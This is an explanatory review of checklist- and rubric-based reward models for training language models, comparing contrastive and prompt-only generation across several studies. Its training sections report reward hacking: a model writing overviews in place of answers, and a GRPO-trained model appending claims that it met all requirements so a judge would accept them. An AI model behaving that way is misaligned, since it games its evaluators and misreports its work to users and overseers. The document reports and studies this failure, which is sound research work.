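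Pass rates from one fixed checklist are also convenient because they rank responses consistently. If response A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. When each pair has its own rubric, the preferences can be circular. For example, A can beat B for being complete, B can beat C for being concise, and C can beat A for its examples.

A big advantage of the pair-conditioned design is that it can respond to faults nobody would have predicted. Liu and colleagues give the example of a request for an executive summary of a digital marketing website. One response is a short paragraph, and the other is a long report with headings and lists that stops mid-sentence. A judge without a rubric preferred the long report and called it comprehensive. Their rubric writer then produced two hard rules: the summary must not be cut off, and it must not contain headings or bullet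 points the user didn't request. With these rules, the judge chose the short paragraph.

A checklist writer given only the prompt would probably not have included a check for whether the response ended mid-sentence. But the two rules were written to explain one choice, not to describe a good summary, and they would make a terrible checklist for a third response. A complete, unformatted summary of the wrong company would satisfy both. The rule against formatting is also debatable, because many people would be happy with a few bullet points in an executive summary.

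A weakness of the prompt-only design is that, after training, the rubric writer must generate rubrics directly, with no responses to contrast. It can rely only on what it learned from the pairs about common mistakes, such as exceeding a word limit or citing a source without a date. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the contrast survives in the rubrics it learned from, which makes the rule against concrete facts important.

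### The cost of abstraction

In the rice example, the decisive difference was between refrigerating the rice and leaving it out overnight. Abstracting this to "The response gives accurate and safe advice" removed the detail that a judge without knowledge of bacteria in rice would need. Such a judge could accept the lid and thorough reheating as good advice. A judge with that knowledge can apply the criterion, but might not have needed the rubric.

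*QUBRIC* takes the opposite position. Its prompt forbids abstract criteria that rely on the grader's own knowledge and requires each criterion to contain all the details needed to apply it. For the rice prompt, a criterion could be "Does the response say to refrigerate the rice within about an hour?", which a weak judge can answer just by reading the response.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows how much a concrete criterion can help a judge. A circle of radius 1 touches four surrounding circles of radius r, whose centres form a square, and the task is to find r, which is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. A rubric that required the right distances and correct algebra failed to catch a wrong solution. The judge chose correctly when given the CDRRM rubric, which stated the value of r. Including that value seems to contradict the project's own instructions for writing rubrics, which rule out numbers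 taken from an answer unless the user's prompt requires them.

That success also depended on the rubric writer knowing which of the two answers was correct, because concrete criteria shift the difficult part of the work from the judge to the writer. If the writer had copied the wrong value into the rubric, the judge would have had a precise instruction to prefer the wrong solution.

The best argument for abstract criteria is that a chosen response is only better than the rejected one and may still contain mistakes. If the chosen rice response had said that leftovers keep for two weeks, it would still have been better in other respects, but a concrete rubric could have made the two weeks a requirement. Concrete criteria can also penalise good alternatives. For example, a response that advises freezing the rice straight away might fail a question about the fridge. As a compromise, *MatrixReward*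 asks for criteria that are specific to the prompt but also fit other valid answers.

The balance should depend on the task. Few facts matter in a poem or a character description, so a principle about originality may be as much as anyone can offer. In science and medicine, the details often decide whether an answer is right. OpenRubrics had to generate and label its own pairs for these subjects, and the ban on topic-specific facts applies to them too.

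Making criteria abstract can even undo the benefit of having a pair. In one of the two rubrics for the carbon-capture prompt, four of the nine criteria require the response to be clear, well organised, free of factual errors and relevant to the topic. A model could have written these four for almost any prompt without comparing responses, except that the relevance criterion names direct air carbon capture, even though the rules forbid naming it.

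## Are the resulting checklists better than those written from the prompt alone?

Contrastive checklists seem slightly better than direct ones for training a model, although the evidence comes from a single study. They seem no better at identifying which of two responses people prefer. Some experiments showed much larger gains, but they changed several things at once.

To isolate the effect of contrasting responses, a test would have one model write checklists for the same prompts with and without the responses, then score both sets in the same way. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* comes closest to this test.

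### Ratings of the checklists themselves

Viswanathan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write checklists both ways for the 500 instructions in InFoBench. GPT-4o rated all the lists without being told which method had produced them. The researchers also rated the lists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand.

| | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: contrastive | By hand: direct | By hand: contrastive |
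|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (%) | 40.6 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 56.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 69.2 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Atomicity | 98.6 | 99.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Objectiveness | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 91.9 |
| Naturalness | 88.0 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 93.9 |

Both sets of ratings favour the contrastive lists overall. In the ratings by hand, the contrastive list won on 28 of 50 instructions (56%) and lost on 19 (38%), with three ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in four. GPT-4o preferred the contrastive list 256 times and the prompt-only list 203 times, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. But its preference may not reflect how well the lists work, because a list can look thorough and still be a poor guide to the quality of a response.

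The two evaluations show the same trend in every row except comprehensiveness, though the paper describes them as consistent overall. On comprehensiveness, the researchers rated the contrastive lists 8 points ahead and GPT-4o rated them 4.4 points behind. The disagreement matters because the main complaint about direct generation was that it restates the prompt and leaves things out. One possible explanation is that the 500 instructions include the harder ones, which tend to spell out more requirements. A direct list can copy those requirements one by one, while a writer looking at faulty responses may skip a requirement that every response met. This is a guess, and the researchers and GPT-4o may instead have applied different definitions of comprehensiveness.

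The researchers and GPT-4o also disagreed about atomicity, where the researchers found a gap of 22 points, the largest in the table, and GPT-4o found almost none. Naturalness, however, is slightly lower for contrastive lists in both evaluations. This fits the earlier worry that a writer who has seen responses will add demands the user never made.

### Results after training

A more useful test is whether training with the checklists produces a better model. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with each kind of checklist, using the checklist scores to decide which of two responses the model should learn to prefer. They then tested each trained model on three instruction-following benchmarks. One of these, FollowBench, has two scores here, the share of constraints that a model satisfies and how often it satisfies all of them at once.

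| Benchmark | Before training | Direct checklists | Contrastive checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average of four scores | 77.3 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, share of constraints | 82.6 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| FollowBench, all constraints | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

The paper prints 76.9 as the direct method's IFEval average, but the four scores beside it (74.3, 69.5, 81.5 and 77.9) average 75.8. The error understates the contrastive lists' lead, which is 2.8 points rather than 1.7. It also understates the drop in the model's IFEval average after training on the direct lists, which is 1.5 points.

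On InFoBench, direct and contrastive lists improve the model equally, by about 6 points. On FollowBench, the contrastive lists score 1.9 and 2.5 points higher than the direct ones. The paper calls contrastive lists "crucial" to making this kind of training work, which is fair for IFEval but too strong for InFoBench.

It is unclear how far gaps of 2 or 3 points can be trusted, because the paper gives one score per method and no margin of error. Viswanathan and colleagues warn in a footnote that their trained models varied moderately on IFEval, so slight differences there are probably noise. The contrastive lists score higher on all four IFEval measures, by 2.4 to 3.1 points, but these are four ways of marking the same answers, not four separate confirmations.

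*OpenRubrics* later retested the released contrastive model on InFoBench and reported 81.5 instead of 84.1. The same model's score can therefore change by about as much as the gaps in question when someone else runs the test. But the untrained model's score also dropped, from 78.1 to 76.0, so the gain from training shrank only from 6.0 points to 5.5. Comparisons within one laboratory's set-up are probably more stable than the scores themselves. The table in *OpenRubrics* doesn't include the direct variant, however, so it can't confirm the difference between the two methods.

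The comparison seems fair in other respects. The paper mentions importance weights only for the contrastive method, and the comparison would be less fair if the direct lists had none. However, Zhou and Tan based their software on the original code, and their direct method has both weights and a reference response. If the original did too, the candidate responses were the main difference between the two sets of lists.

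### Telling the better response from the worse

Zhou and Tan compared the two approaches on a different task. They took 100 preference pairs from RewardBench, had GPT-5-mini write a checklist for each prompt, and had GPT-5 answer the questions for both responses. A method wins a pair when the chosen response scores higher.

The direct lists, which followed TICK, won 75 pairs, lost 10 and tied 15. The contrastive lists won 70, lost 16 and tied 14. The direct lists also had a wider average gap between the chosen and rejected scores, at 0.29 against 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

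The direct lists won five more pairs than the contrastive lists, but with 100 pairs, each win rate has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Both methods scored the same pairs, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed on a pair. The direct lists' lead in wins would be most convincing if they won every pair that the contrastive lists won, plus five more. Even then, a five-to-zero split in either direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

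Other differences make the result harder to interpret. The direct lists used the plain pass rate and the contrastive lists used importance weights, so the scoring formula changed along with the method. The contrastive variant had no reference response, unlike the main version of the method. The paper also doesn't name the models that wrote the candidates. If GPT-5-mini wrote all of them, there may have been little to contrast. But Zhou and Tan ran this experiment to check that their software works, and both methods pass that test easily.

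They also tried the software on peer review, using 100 pairs of reviews and author rebuttals from ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference. They chose that year because its data include whether reviewers changed their ratings after reading the rebuttal. A good checklist for rebuttals should give higher scores to those that reviewers received well.

The pass rate on the direct lists correlated at 0.253 with the reviewer's rating, against 0.219 for the contrastive lists. In samples of 100, chance routinely moves a correlation by 0.1, so this difference means very little. The contrastive lists were also slightly worse at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. At predicting whether a reviewer would change the rating, the direct lists scored 0.587 and the contrastive lists 0.531, where guessing scores 0.5. Neither result was statistically significant.

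Checklists that covered the whole dataset did better on that last measure. One built from experts' dimensions of quality scored 0.668, and one built from reviewers' comments scored 0.630. Perhaps much the same things persuade reviewers from one paper to the next, so a separate checklist for every rebuttal adds little. The measure is also a hard test for any checklist, because a reviewer's rating depends mostly on the paper, however good the rebuttal is.

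### A large gain, but perhaps not from contrast

Liu and colleagues report the most impressive results. Their method, CDRRM, diagnoses each response separately before writing a rubric. They compared it with a judge that had no rubric and with a "one-step" version that skipped the diagnosis. All three use Qwen3-8B, and the scores are the percentage of preference pairs in which the judge picks the right response.

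| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| One-step rubric | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Diagnosis, then rubric | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The 6.8-point gain over the one-step rubric is too big to be sampling error, since RewardBench alone has almost 3,000 pairs. Most of the gain comes from RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle mistakes and avoids favoring responses for their length and formatting.

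The one-step rubric writer probably saw both responses rather than the prompt alone, though the paper doesn't print its instructions. The trained rubric writer receives both responses, and the paper describes the one-step version as the same system without the diagnosis stage. Liu and colleagues also direct their criticism of one-step generation mainly at OpenRubrics, which is itself contrastive. If the one-step writer did see both responses, both versions are contrastive, and the 6.8 points measure the benefit of diagnosing responses carefully before writing criteria. If it saw only the prompt, the 6.8 points combine that benefit with the benefit of seeing the responses. In either case, the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of contrast.

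The printed examples help explain the gain. In one, a user asks whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language. The better response is short and complete, and the worse one is long, full of headings and cut off mid-sentence. The one-step rubric requires the answer to call JavaScript mainly a front-end language, mention Node.js (which runs it on servers) and make clear that it can do both jobs. Both responses meet these requirements, so the judge chose on grounds outside the rubric and picked the longer one. With the CDRRM rubric, which required a complete answer, the judge picked the better response.

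Another user asks for a C++ function called "int_to_mini_romank", and the worse response leaves off the final "k". The one-step rubric has no rule about the name, and the judge again picks the worse response. The CDRRM rubric requires the exact name. But the name is in the prompt, so a careful writer could have included that rule without seeing any responses. Seeing two responses with different names does make the requirement hard to overlook, though a better prompt for direct generation might achieve the same thing.

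### Experiments that changed several things at once

*OpenRubrics* reports an even larger improvement. An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics and then judged with them was right 57.7% of the time on average, and the finished system, Rubric-RM, reached 70.1%. The paper says this gain validates contrastive generation and the consistency filter.

It doesn't isolate either of them, because the team also fine-tuned the rubric writer on rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini and the judge on verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. An 8-billion-parameter model would probably improve a good deal from that training even if GPT-4.1-Mini had written the training rubrics from the prompt alone. The right control would have been a model trained on such prompt-only rubrics.

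The gain is also uneven. Just over half of it comes from two of the ten test sets, both from RewardBench 2. Accuracy rises from 8.1% to 34.4% on one and from 44.0% to 82.2% on the other. When an untrained judge scores only 8.1%, a vague rubric is not its main problem. The same objection applies to the paper's similar claim about HealthBench, a medical benchmark where the score rises from 51.8 to 68.3.

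*RubricHub* (2026) adds its improvements one at a time, but its first step combines two, giving the rubric writer a set of principles and grounding the criteria in responses. Together, these raised the score over naive rubric generation by 2.9 points on HealthBench and 2.4 on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. Some of that gain may be due to the principles. Grounding a criterion in a response is also different from contrasting a good response with a bad one.

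Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence that responses are useful, at least for choosing between rubrics. Their method starts with a directly generated rubric and improves it over several rounds, using synthetic responses to decide which of two rubrics is better. The full method averages 79.24% across nine evaluation sets. When the model compares the wording of the rubrics instead of using responses, the average falls to 74.28%, with lower scores on eight of the nine sets. With only one round of revision, the full method's average falls to 73.41%.

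That is a gain of about 5 points from using responses, with the repeated revision still in place. However, the responses here are used to test criteria that a model has already proposed, whereas contrastive generation uses them to suggest the criteria. A model might be bad at coming up with good questions from a pair of responses but still benefit from testing its questions on one.

### When any checklist helps

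All of these comparisons assume that the judge needs a checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues tested that assumption with eight judge models and six ways of writing checklists without showing the writer a response. They used 885 response pairs and 250 individually rated responses, all with human labels.

One study used a checklist only when the judge seemed unsure. The judge first gave ten verdicts on each pair of responses without a checklist. A seven-to-three split, for instance, counted as an inconsistency of 3. The judge then used a checklist only if the inconsistency reached a set threshold. For five of the eight judges, including GPT-4o, selective use often beat both always using a checklist and never using one.

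The difference was statistically significant in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about two or three. None of the 48 combinations showed a significant difference for individual ratings from 1 to 5, where doubt was measured by how much the ten ratings varied.

If a judge gives the same verdict ten times without a checklist, a better checklist can help little and may even do harm. A test set full of such easy pairs would make direct and contrastive checklists look equally good. Many of the 100 RewardBench pairs may well be easy, though Zhou and Tan didn't measure how sure the judge was without a checklist.

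Results for the larger models in *OpenRubrics* also show that the benefit depends on the task. Adding rubrics without fine-tuning raised these models' average accuracy from 64.9% to 71.3%. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on the test for following precise instructions, but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on ordinary chat. If two ways of writing checklists are compared only on ordinary chat, both might make the judge less accurate.

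One of the six methods falls between direct and contrastive generation. It tells the writer to consider possible answers to the prompt, so that a question can mention a specific fact such as the height of Mount Everest. On response pairs, this method was the best for GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, while three other judges did best with TICK. Some writers may get part of the benefit of contrast by considering possible responses without generating them, which takes much less compute.

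Human labels also have limits. Furuhashi and colleagues found that many questions with little relation to the human scores still overlapped with criteria that people had written themselves. A reasonable question can fail to predict the scores, perhaps because the people giving them were inconsistent. Tests based on agreement with human scores may therefore undervalue some good questions, whichever method produced them.

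### Why the results may differ

Contrastive lists did better in the training experiment, but direct ones did slightly better in the RewardBench experiment. The results are close enough that chance alone could explain the disagreement, though there are other plausible reasons.

One possible explanation is the strength of the model writing the checklist. GPT-5-mini is newer than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and may be better at predicting what could go wrong with a response. The better a writer is at this, the less it gains from seeing actual failures. If so, contrast is most useful with weaker writers, and its advantage should shrink as models improve. This hypothesis is reasonable, but neither experiment can confirm it because neither varied the writer.

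The type of task seems a less promising explanation. InFoBench, IFEval and FollowBench all consist of prompts with explicit constraints, which might favor direct lists because the writer can copy the constraints down. But the two kinds of list tied on InFoBench, and the contrastive lists did better on IFEval and FollowBench.

The difference in outcomes, choosing between two finished responses versus training a model, may matter more. Viswanathan and colleagues note that accuracy on RewardBench is a poor guide to how useful a scoring method is in training, so both findings could be right. Neither paper tests contrastive checklists on both outcomes. The checklists Viswanathan and colleagues used on RewardBench were not contrastive, and Zhou and Tan report no training results for either kind of checklist.

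Contrastive lists might help more in training because the candidate responses came from models of the same family as the one being trained, and no larger, so the lists may have described faults it was prone to. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the model had already been trained to follow instructions and so had little left to learn from questions that restated the prompt. RewardBench pairs come from other models, whose mistakes may be different.

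Finally, the two experiments scored responses differently. In the training experiment, the judge gave each response 25 scores from 0 to 100 on every question, and the researchers averaged them. Even a vague question can separate two responses on that scale, for example if the judge gives one 80 and the other 65. With AutoChecklist's yes/no answers, both responses might pass.

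## How well do these checklists work as a training signal?

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, contrastive checklists were the only reward compared that improved an already capable small model on all five benchmarks, though a leading reward model beat them on two. Most of the evidence comes from training on pairs of responses collected in advance. Results are less conclusive when the model keeps generating new responses during training.

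### From checklist scores to preference pairs

Viswanathan and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn high rewards, and here the rewards come from checklist scores:

1. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each prompt.
2. A much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each response from 0 to 100 on each checklist question. It does this 25 times, and the researchers take the average.
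3. If a question has a program, a pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0. The question's score is then the mean of the program's result and the judge's average.
4. The importance weights combine the question scores into one score for the response.
5. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question. The higher-scoring response becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected".

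Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make each chosen response more likely and each rejected one less likely, while keeping the model close to its starting point.

Suppose the model gives two responses to "make a sentence with 'dense'", "Forest the dense very" and "The fog was too dense to drive in". Both contain the word, so both might score about 98 on the first question, which has a weight of 100. On the second question, which covers grammar and coherence and has a weight of 75, they might score 20 and 96. The weighted averages would be 65 and 97, and the 76-point gap on grammar would probably keep the pair in the training data.

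The filter should drop pairs whose two responses are about equally good. Two real responses to this prompt were fine sentences about a forest, and the judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Skywork, a leading reward model, gave them 33.1 and 8.0, a gap about as large as the one between its scores for a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of fragments.

But the filter compares responses on single questions, not on their total scores. Of the four party notes from earlier, one apologised and another was too long. Each failed one question with a weight of 100, so their totals would be close. The filter would probably still keep the pair, because the notes differ so much on those two questions. A small error by the judge could then determine which note the model learns to prefer.

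### Results for the tuned model

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the model with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge giving overall scores without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
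| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use general requests and score a model by how often its response beats a fixed opponent's. Skywork is slightly ahead of the checklists on Arena-Hard and 8.6 points ahead on AlpacaEval. Longer responses may explain part of the AlpacaEval lead, which shrinks to 4.4 points on the version that corrects for length. Checklists do best on FollowBench and InFoBench, where prompts have explicit constraints. They also raised the IFEval average by 1.3 points, while the three alternatives lowered it by about 1 or 2. The paper's title therefore fairly summarizes the results for explicit constraints, but not for general chat.

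The judge without a checklist is the most informative comparison because it is the same model with a nearly identical prompt and also gives 25 scores. Training with it made the model worse on all four benchmarks in the table. The jumbled Spanish translation may show why, since the judge scored it 100 out of 100 without a checklist and 0 with one. The judge's FollowBench score may be unreliable, though, because the paper prints identical figures for this judge and another baseline on the three hardest levels, probably by mistake.

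The programs also contributed. On FollowBench, the model scored 73.8 when only the judge answered the questions, 73.6 when only programs did, and 75.3 with both. The version without programs did better on format constraints (68.7 against 64.0), even though programs should be especially good at checking those, but scores for single types of constraint are probably noisy.

Results were mixed for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that hasn't been tuned to follow instructions. Checklists raised its FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8. Checklists barely changed its Arena-Hard score, which went from 19.6 to 19.4. Training with checklists but without the programs gave higher scores, 55.3 on FollowBench and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. The programs may have lowered the scores because a base model writes more nonsense that happens to pass an exact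 check, as the Spanish jumble did, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Overviews in place of answers

In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the party note, it might write, "This note warns your neighbour about Saturday's party and mentions that the music stops at 11 pm." The overview gives the time, is short and doesn't apologise, so it could pass most of the checklist even though it wouldn't work as a note to a neighbour.

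This looks like reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with a weight of 100. It covers whether the response addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and whether its tone suits the context.

The universal requirement breaks two of the paper's own rules for checklists, since it is neither atomic nor very objective. It came from observing the trained model. The candidate responses probably wouldn't have suggested it, because the small models that wrote them had never trained on a checklist and so had no particular reason to write overviews. Some later methods update the criteria during training to catch such faults. The main results all include the universal requirement, so they don't show how much it helps.

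### The cost of grading

Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while DPO training took about 3. Most of the grading time came from asking the judge for 25 scores per question. Grading took 72 hours with 10 scores, 40 with five, and 32 with three.

Fewer scores made little difference on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains became less consistent, with clear losses on constraints about content and situation. Five scores may therefore be enough for simple constraints, and using only five cuts the time by more than half.

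The judge also has about ten times as many parameters as the model it trains, so these experiments can't show whether checklists would help a model that has no stronger model to grade it.

### Policy models trained with Rubric-RM

*OpenRubrics* trains the same starting model (the policy model) with DPO, but uses Rubric-RM to choose the better response in each pair. Rubric-RM's rubric writer learned from contrastive rubrics.

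| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | Rubric-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average of four scores | 77.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| InFoBench, original figures | 78.1 | 84.1 | |
| InFoBench, OpenRubrics figures | 76.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 52.9 |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 42.8 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 47.0 |
| WildBench | 48.7 | 50.5 | 53.6 |

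Whether Rubric-RM beats the checklist model on InFoBench depends on which score is used for the checklist model. The lower score, 81.5, is probably fairer to compare with Rubric-RM's 83.0 because the same team measured both. With that score, Rubric-RM is ahead on every benchmark except Arena-Hard without style correction.

Better rubrics may not be the reason. The checklist model was trained on its data twice, with a peak learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) ten times that used with Rubric-RM. OpenRubrics also mixed some ordinary fine-tuning into DPO. It didn't test rubrics written from the prompt alone, either here or when evaluating Rubric-RM as a judge.

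In medicine, the gain was small. On HealthBench, Rubric-RM raised the model's score from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 for ArmoRM and 22.7 for RM-R1, a reward model that reasons before it judges.

### Online training

DPO as described so far is offline, because the researchers collect all the pairs before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training and receives rewards for them. This gives it more chances to improve, but also to exploit weaknesses in the reward. Neither of the two projects above used online reinforcement learning.

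*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a successor to Rubric-RM. After initial training on synthetic rubrics and verdicts, the rubric writer and the judge take turns learning. Both receive a reward when the judge picks the response labelled as better.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. Rubric-ARM can only compare responses, so the model also writes a reference response, always choosing the most likely next word. The judge compares each new response with the reference in both orders. Two wins earn a reward of 1, one win earns 0.5, and no wins earn 0.

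The model's average rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for RM-R1. About 60% of the gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose by 22.7 points, or 8.6 after correcting for length. The model had probably learned to write longer answers, which tend to score higher on the benchmark.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, got a much worse result from GRPO with Rubric-ARM. The model's IFEval average fell from 77.0 to 73.8, whereas in the earlier experiment it rose from 77.3 to about 81. Liu and Wang also worked on the earlier paper, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the drop. They trained each model only once, so the drop may be due to chance, and differences in the training set-up could also matter.

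The model learned to end some responses with an explicit claim that it had followed the instructions. It did this in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses after training, up from one before. A judge that only reads the response may accept such a claim, especially about something tedious to check, such as a word count.

The additions could also break the instructions. If a user wants everything in lower case, adding "This response meets ALL requirements" violates that request. On another benchmark, MulDimIF, the model's failure rate on capitalization constraints rose from 4% to 63%. The model scored 12 points higher on a more lenient IFEval check, which also tests the response without its first line, last line or bold formatting. This suggests that many of the answers were fine apart from what the model had added around them.

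Online training can also give rewards for parts of a task. *CM2* (2026) does this for models that use tools over many steps. A step earns a reward when it satisfies a new checklist item whose prerequisites were all already met. For example, a model booking a flight might earn nothing for the booking if it hadn't first checked the dates.

### Ranking responses well and training models well

Training a model is expensive, so researchers often test a reward by how accurately it picks the better response in a preference pair. Checklists look weaker on this test. On RewardBench, they picked the better response in 80.7% of hard chat pairs, 88.5% of reasoning pairs and 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 89.9%, 98.1% and 93.0% for Skywork.

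The RewardBench checklists were not contrastive, so these figures don't show how well contrastive checklists work. The weakness on safety is unsurprising, because a checklist for a harmful request will tend to include whether the response does what the user wanted, and a refusal would fail that item. Viswanathan and colleagues say that checklist feedback is no substitute for safety training.

Skywork ranks responses more accurately, but training with it lowered the model's scores on IFEval and FollowBench. Training with it also produced the best AlpacaEval score, so Skywork's accuracy carried over to some tasks.

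Liu and Wang compare four rewards more directly, using the same starting model for each. Two are versions of their system, ReVeR, which writes criteria from the prompt alone, scores each response separately and runs programs for exact checks. In the second version, the rubric writer gets extra training on preference pairs.

| Reward | Ranking accuracy (%) | Policy average after DPO | Policy average after GRPO |
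|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 63.9 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR | 68.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, extra training | 69.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

In most of the table, the rewards that rank responses more accurately also produce better policy models. The big exception is Rubric-ARM with GRPO, the only run that went wrong. Liu and Wang conclude that ranking accuracy and usefulness in training are distinct. It is fairer to say that accuracy is a helpful guide to usefulness but doesn't predict reward hacking, because the responses in a ranking test come from models that haven't learned to exploit the judge.

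ReVeR's results also show that a reward can work well without contrastive criteria. They don't show that generating criteria directly is better, because ReVeR also differs from the other two in its judge, its newer underlying models and its use of programs.

The extra training raised ReVeR's ranking accuracy by one point but made its rubrics less like those written by experts. On instruction-following prompts, their match with expert rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1, on a measure that combines how many expert criteria they include and how many of their own criteria match an expert's. The rubric writer dropped some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general ones, such as accuracy. It was rewarded only when the better response in a pair got the higher score. If both responses were in Spanish, a yes/no rule about Spanish couldn't separate them, but a 0-to-100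 score for accuracy usually could.

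## Do the criteria reflect the weaknesses of the models that wrote the bad responses?

The criteria must reflect those models' weaknesses to some extent, because comparing responses can only reveal how they differ. If weak models wrote the bad responses, many of the criteria will describe mistakes that stronger models no longer make. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training models with rubrics based on stronger responses gave better results than using rubrics based on weaker ones. It is less clear that weak responses are a poor choice when the model being trained is also weak.

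### How the choice of models changes the criteria

For a criterion c, let

d(c) = pass rate among the better responses − pass rate among the worse responses

A discriminative criterion has a large positive d. If d is close to zero, the criterion doesn't help tell the two groups apart, and if d is negative, it favours the worse group. Contrastive generation in effect searches for criteria with a large d, although the model writing the checklist usually has to guess d from a few responses. With a single preference pair, d can only be 1, 0 or −1.

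In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) measure d directly and call it the "strong–weak edge". They sample five responses from a strong model and three from a weaker one, have a judge check each response against each criterion three times, and subtract one pass rate from the other.

The value of d depends on the responses as well as the criterion. Consider an invented example in which a user wants a newsletter summary of a study on coffee and sleep. The study found that people who drank more coffee slept less, but they had decided for themselves how much to drink, so it can't show that the coffee was the cause. Three models of different strength might pass three criteria at these rates:

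| Criterion | 0.5B model | 7B model | Much stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary about the study? | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| Does it report the main result correctly? | 15% | 70% | 100% |
| Does it explain that the study can't show cause? | 0% | 2% | 60% |

Subtracting these rates gives d, in percentage points, for each pairing of models:

| Criterion | 7B against 0.5B | Strong against 7B | Strong against 0.5B |
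|---|---|---|---|
| About the study | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Main result | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| Cause | 2 | 58 | 60 |

Comparing the two small models would probably produce the first two criteria but not the third. A checklist with only those two would give average scores of 27.5% to the 0.5B model, 84% to the 7B model and 100% to the strong model. It couldn't identify the strong model's best responses, because it would give all of them full marks, including the 40% that don't explain the limits of the study. We would miss this problem if we tested the checklist only on the small models, where it would look excellent.

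Comparing the strong model's response with the 0.5B model's could lead to all three criteria. But if the weak response isn't about the study, that fault alone explains why it is worse, and the writer may not look for subtler ones.

Two responses from the strong model would never differ on the first two criteria. The chance that exactly one response explains the problem with cause is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, so contrasting the two would suggest the third criterion about half the time.

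### What every candidate gets right or wrong

Contrast has two blind spots, because d is zero both when every candidate satisfies a criterion and when every candidate fails it.

A checklist that only has to rank similar responses can omit a criterion that all of them satisfy. But omitting it can do harm in training, because a model may lose a good property that no question checks for. The overviews from the previous section, which a model wrote in place of answers, are a likely example.

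Every candidate fails the requirements that only a stronger model would meet, and these failures are hard to notice because the candidates all omit the same thing. Two paragraphs of commentary after a haiku are easy to spot, but if four coffee summaries all leave out the point about cause, comparing them won't expose the omission. Comparing the candidates with a reference response can reveal what they miss, unless the writer of the reference misses it too.

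When Tkachenko and colleagues look for criteria to add to a rubric, they ignore any that every sample response passes every time, because they don't want basic criteria that any existing model would meet. They keep criteria that every response fails, and their later pruning step removes a criterion because of its edge only if that edge is below −0.10.

But an earlier step in their method favors rubrics without these harder criteria. From five draft rubrics, it picks the one whose criteria have the highest average edge, and a criterion that every response fails has an edge of zero. In the coffee example, the first two criteria have an average edge of 56.5 points when the 7B model is compared with the 0.5B model. Adding the third lowers the average to 38, so this step would choose the shorter list, even though the longer one is better for judging a strong model.

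### Easy questions in published checklists

Some of the questions printed in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* look very easy for a capable model to satisfy. They include "Is the generated text in Spanish?", for a request to translate a simple greeting, and "Does the generated text contain the word 'dense'?", for a request to use that word in a sentence.

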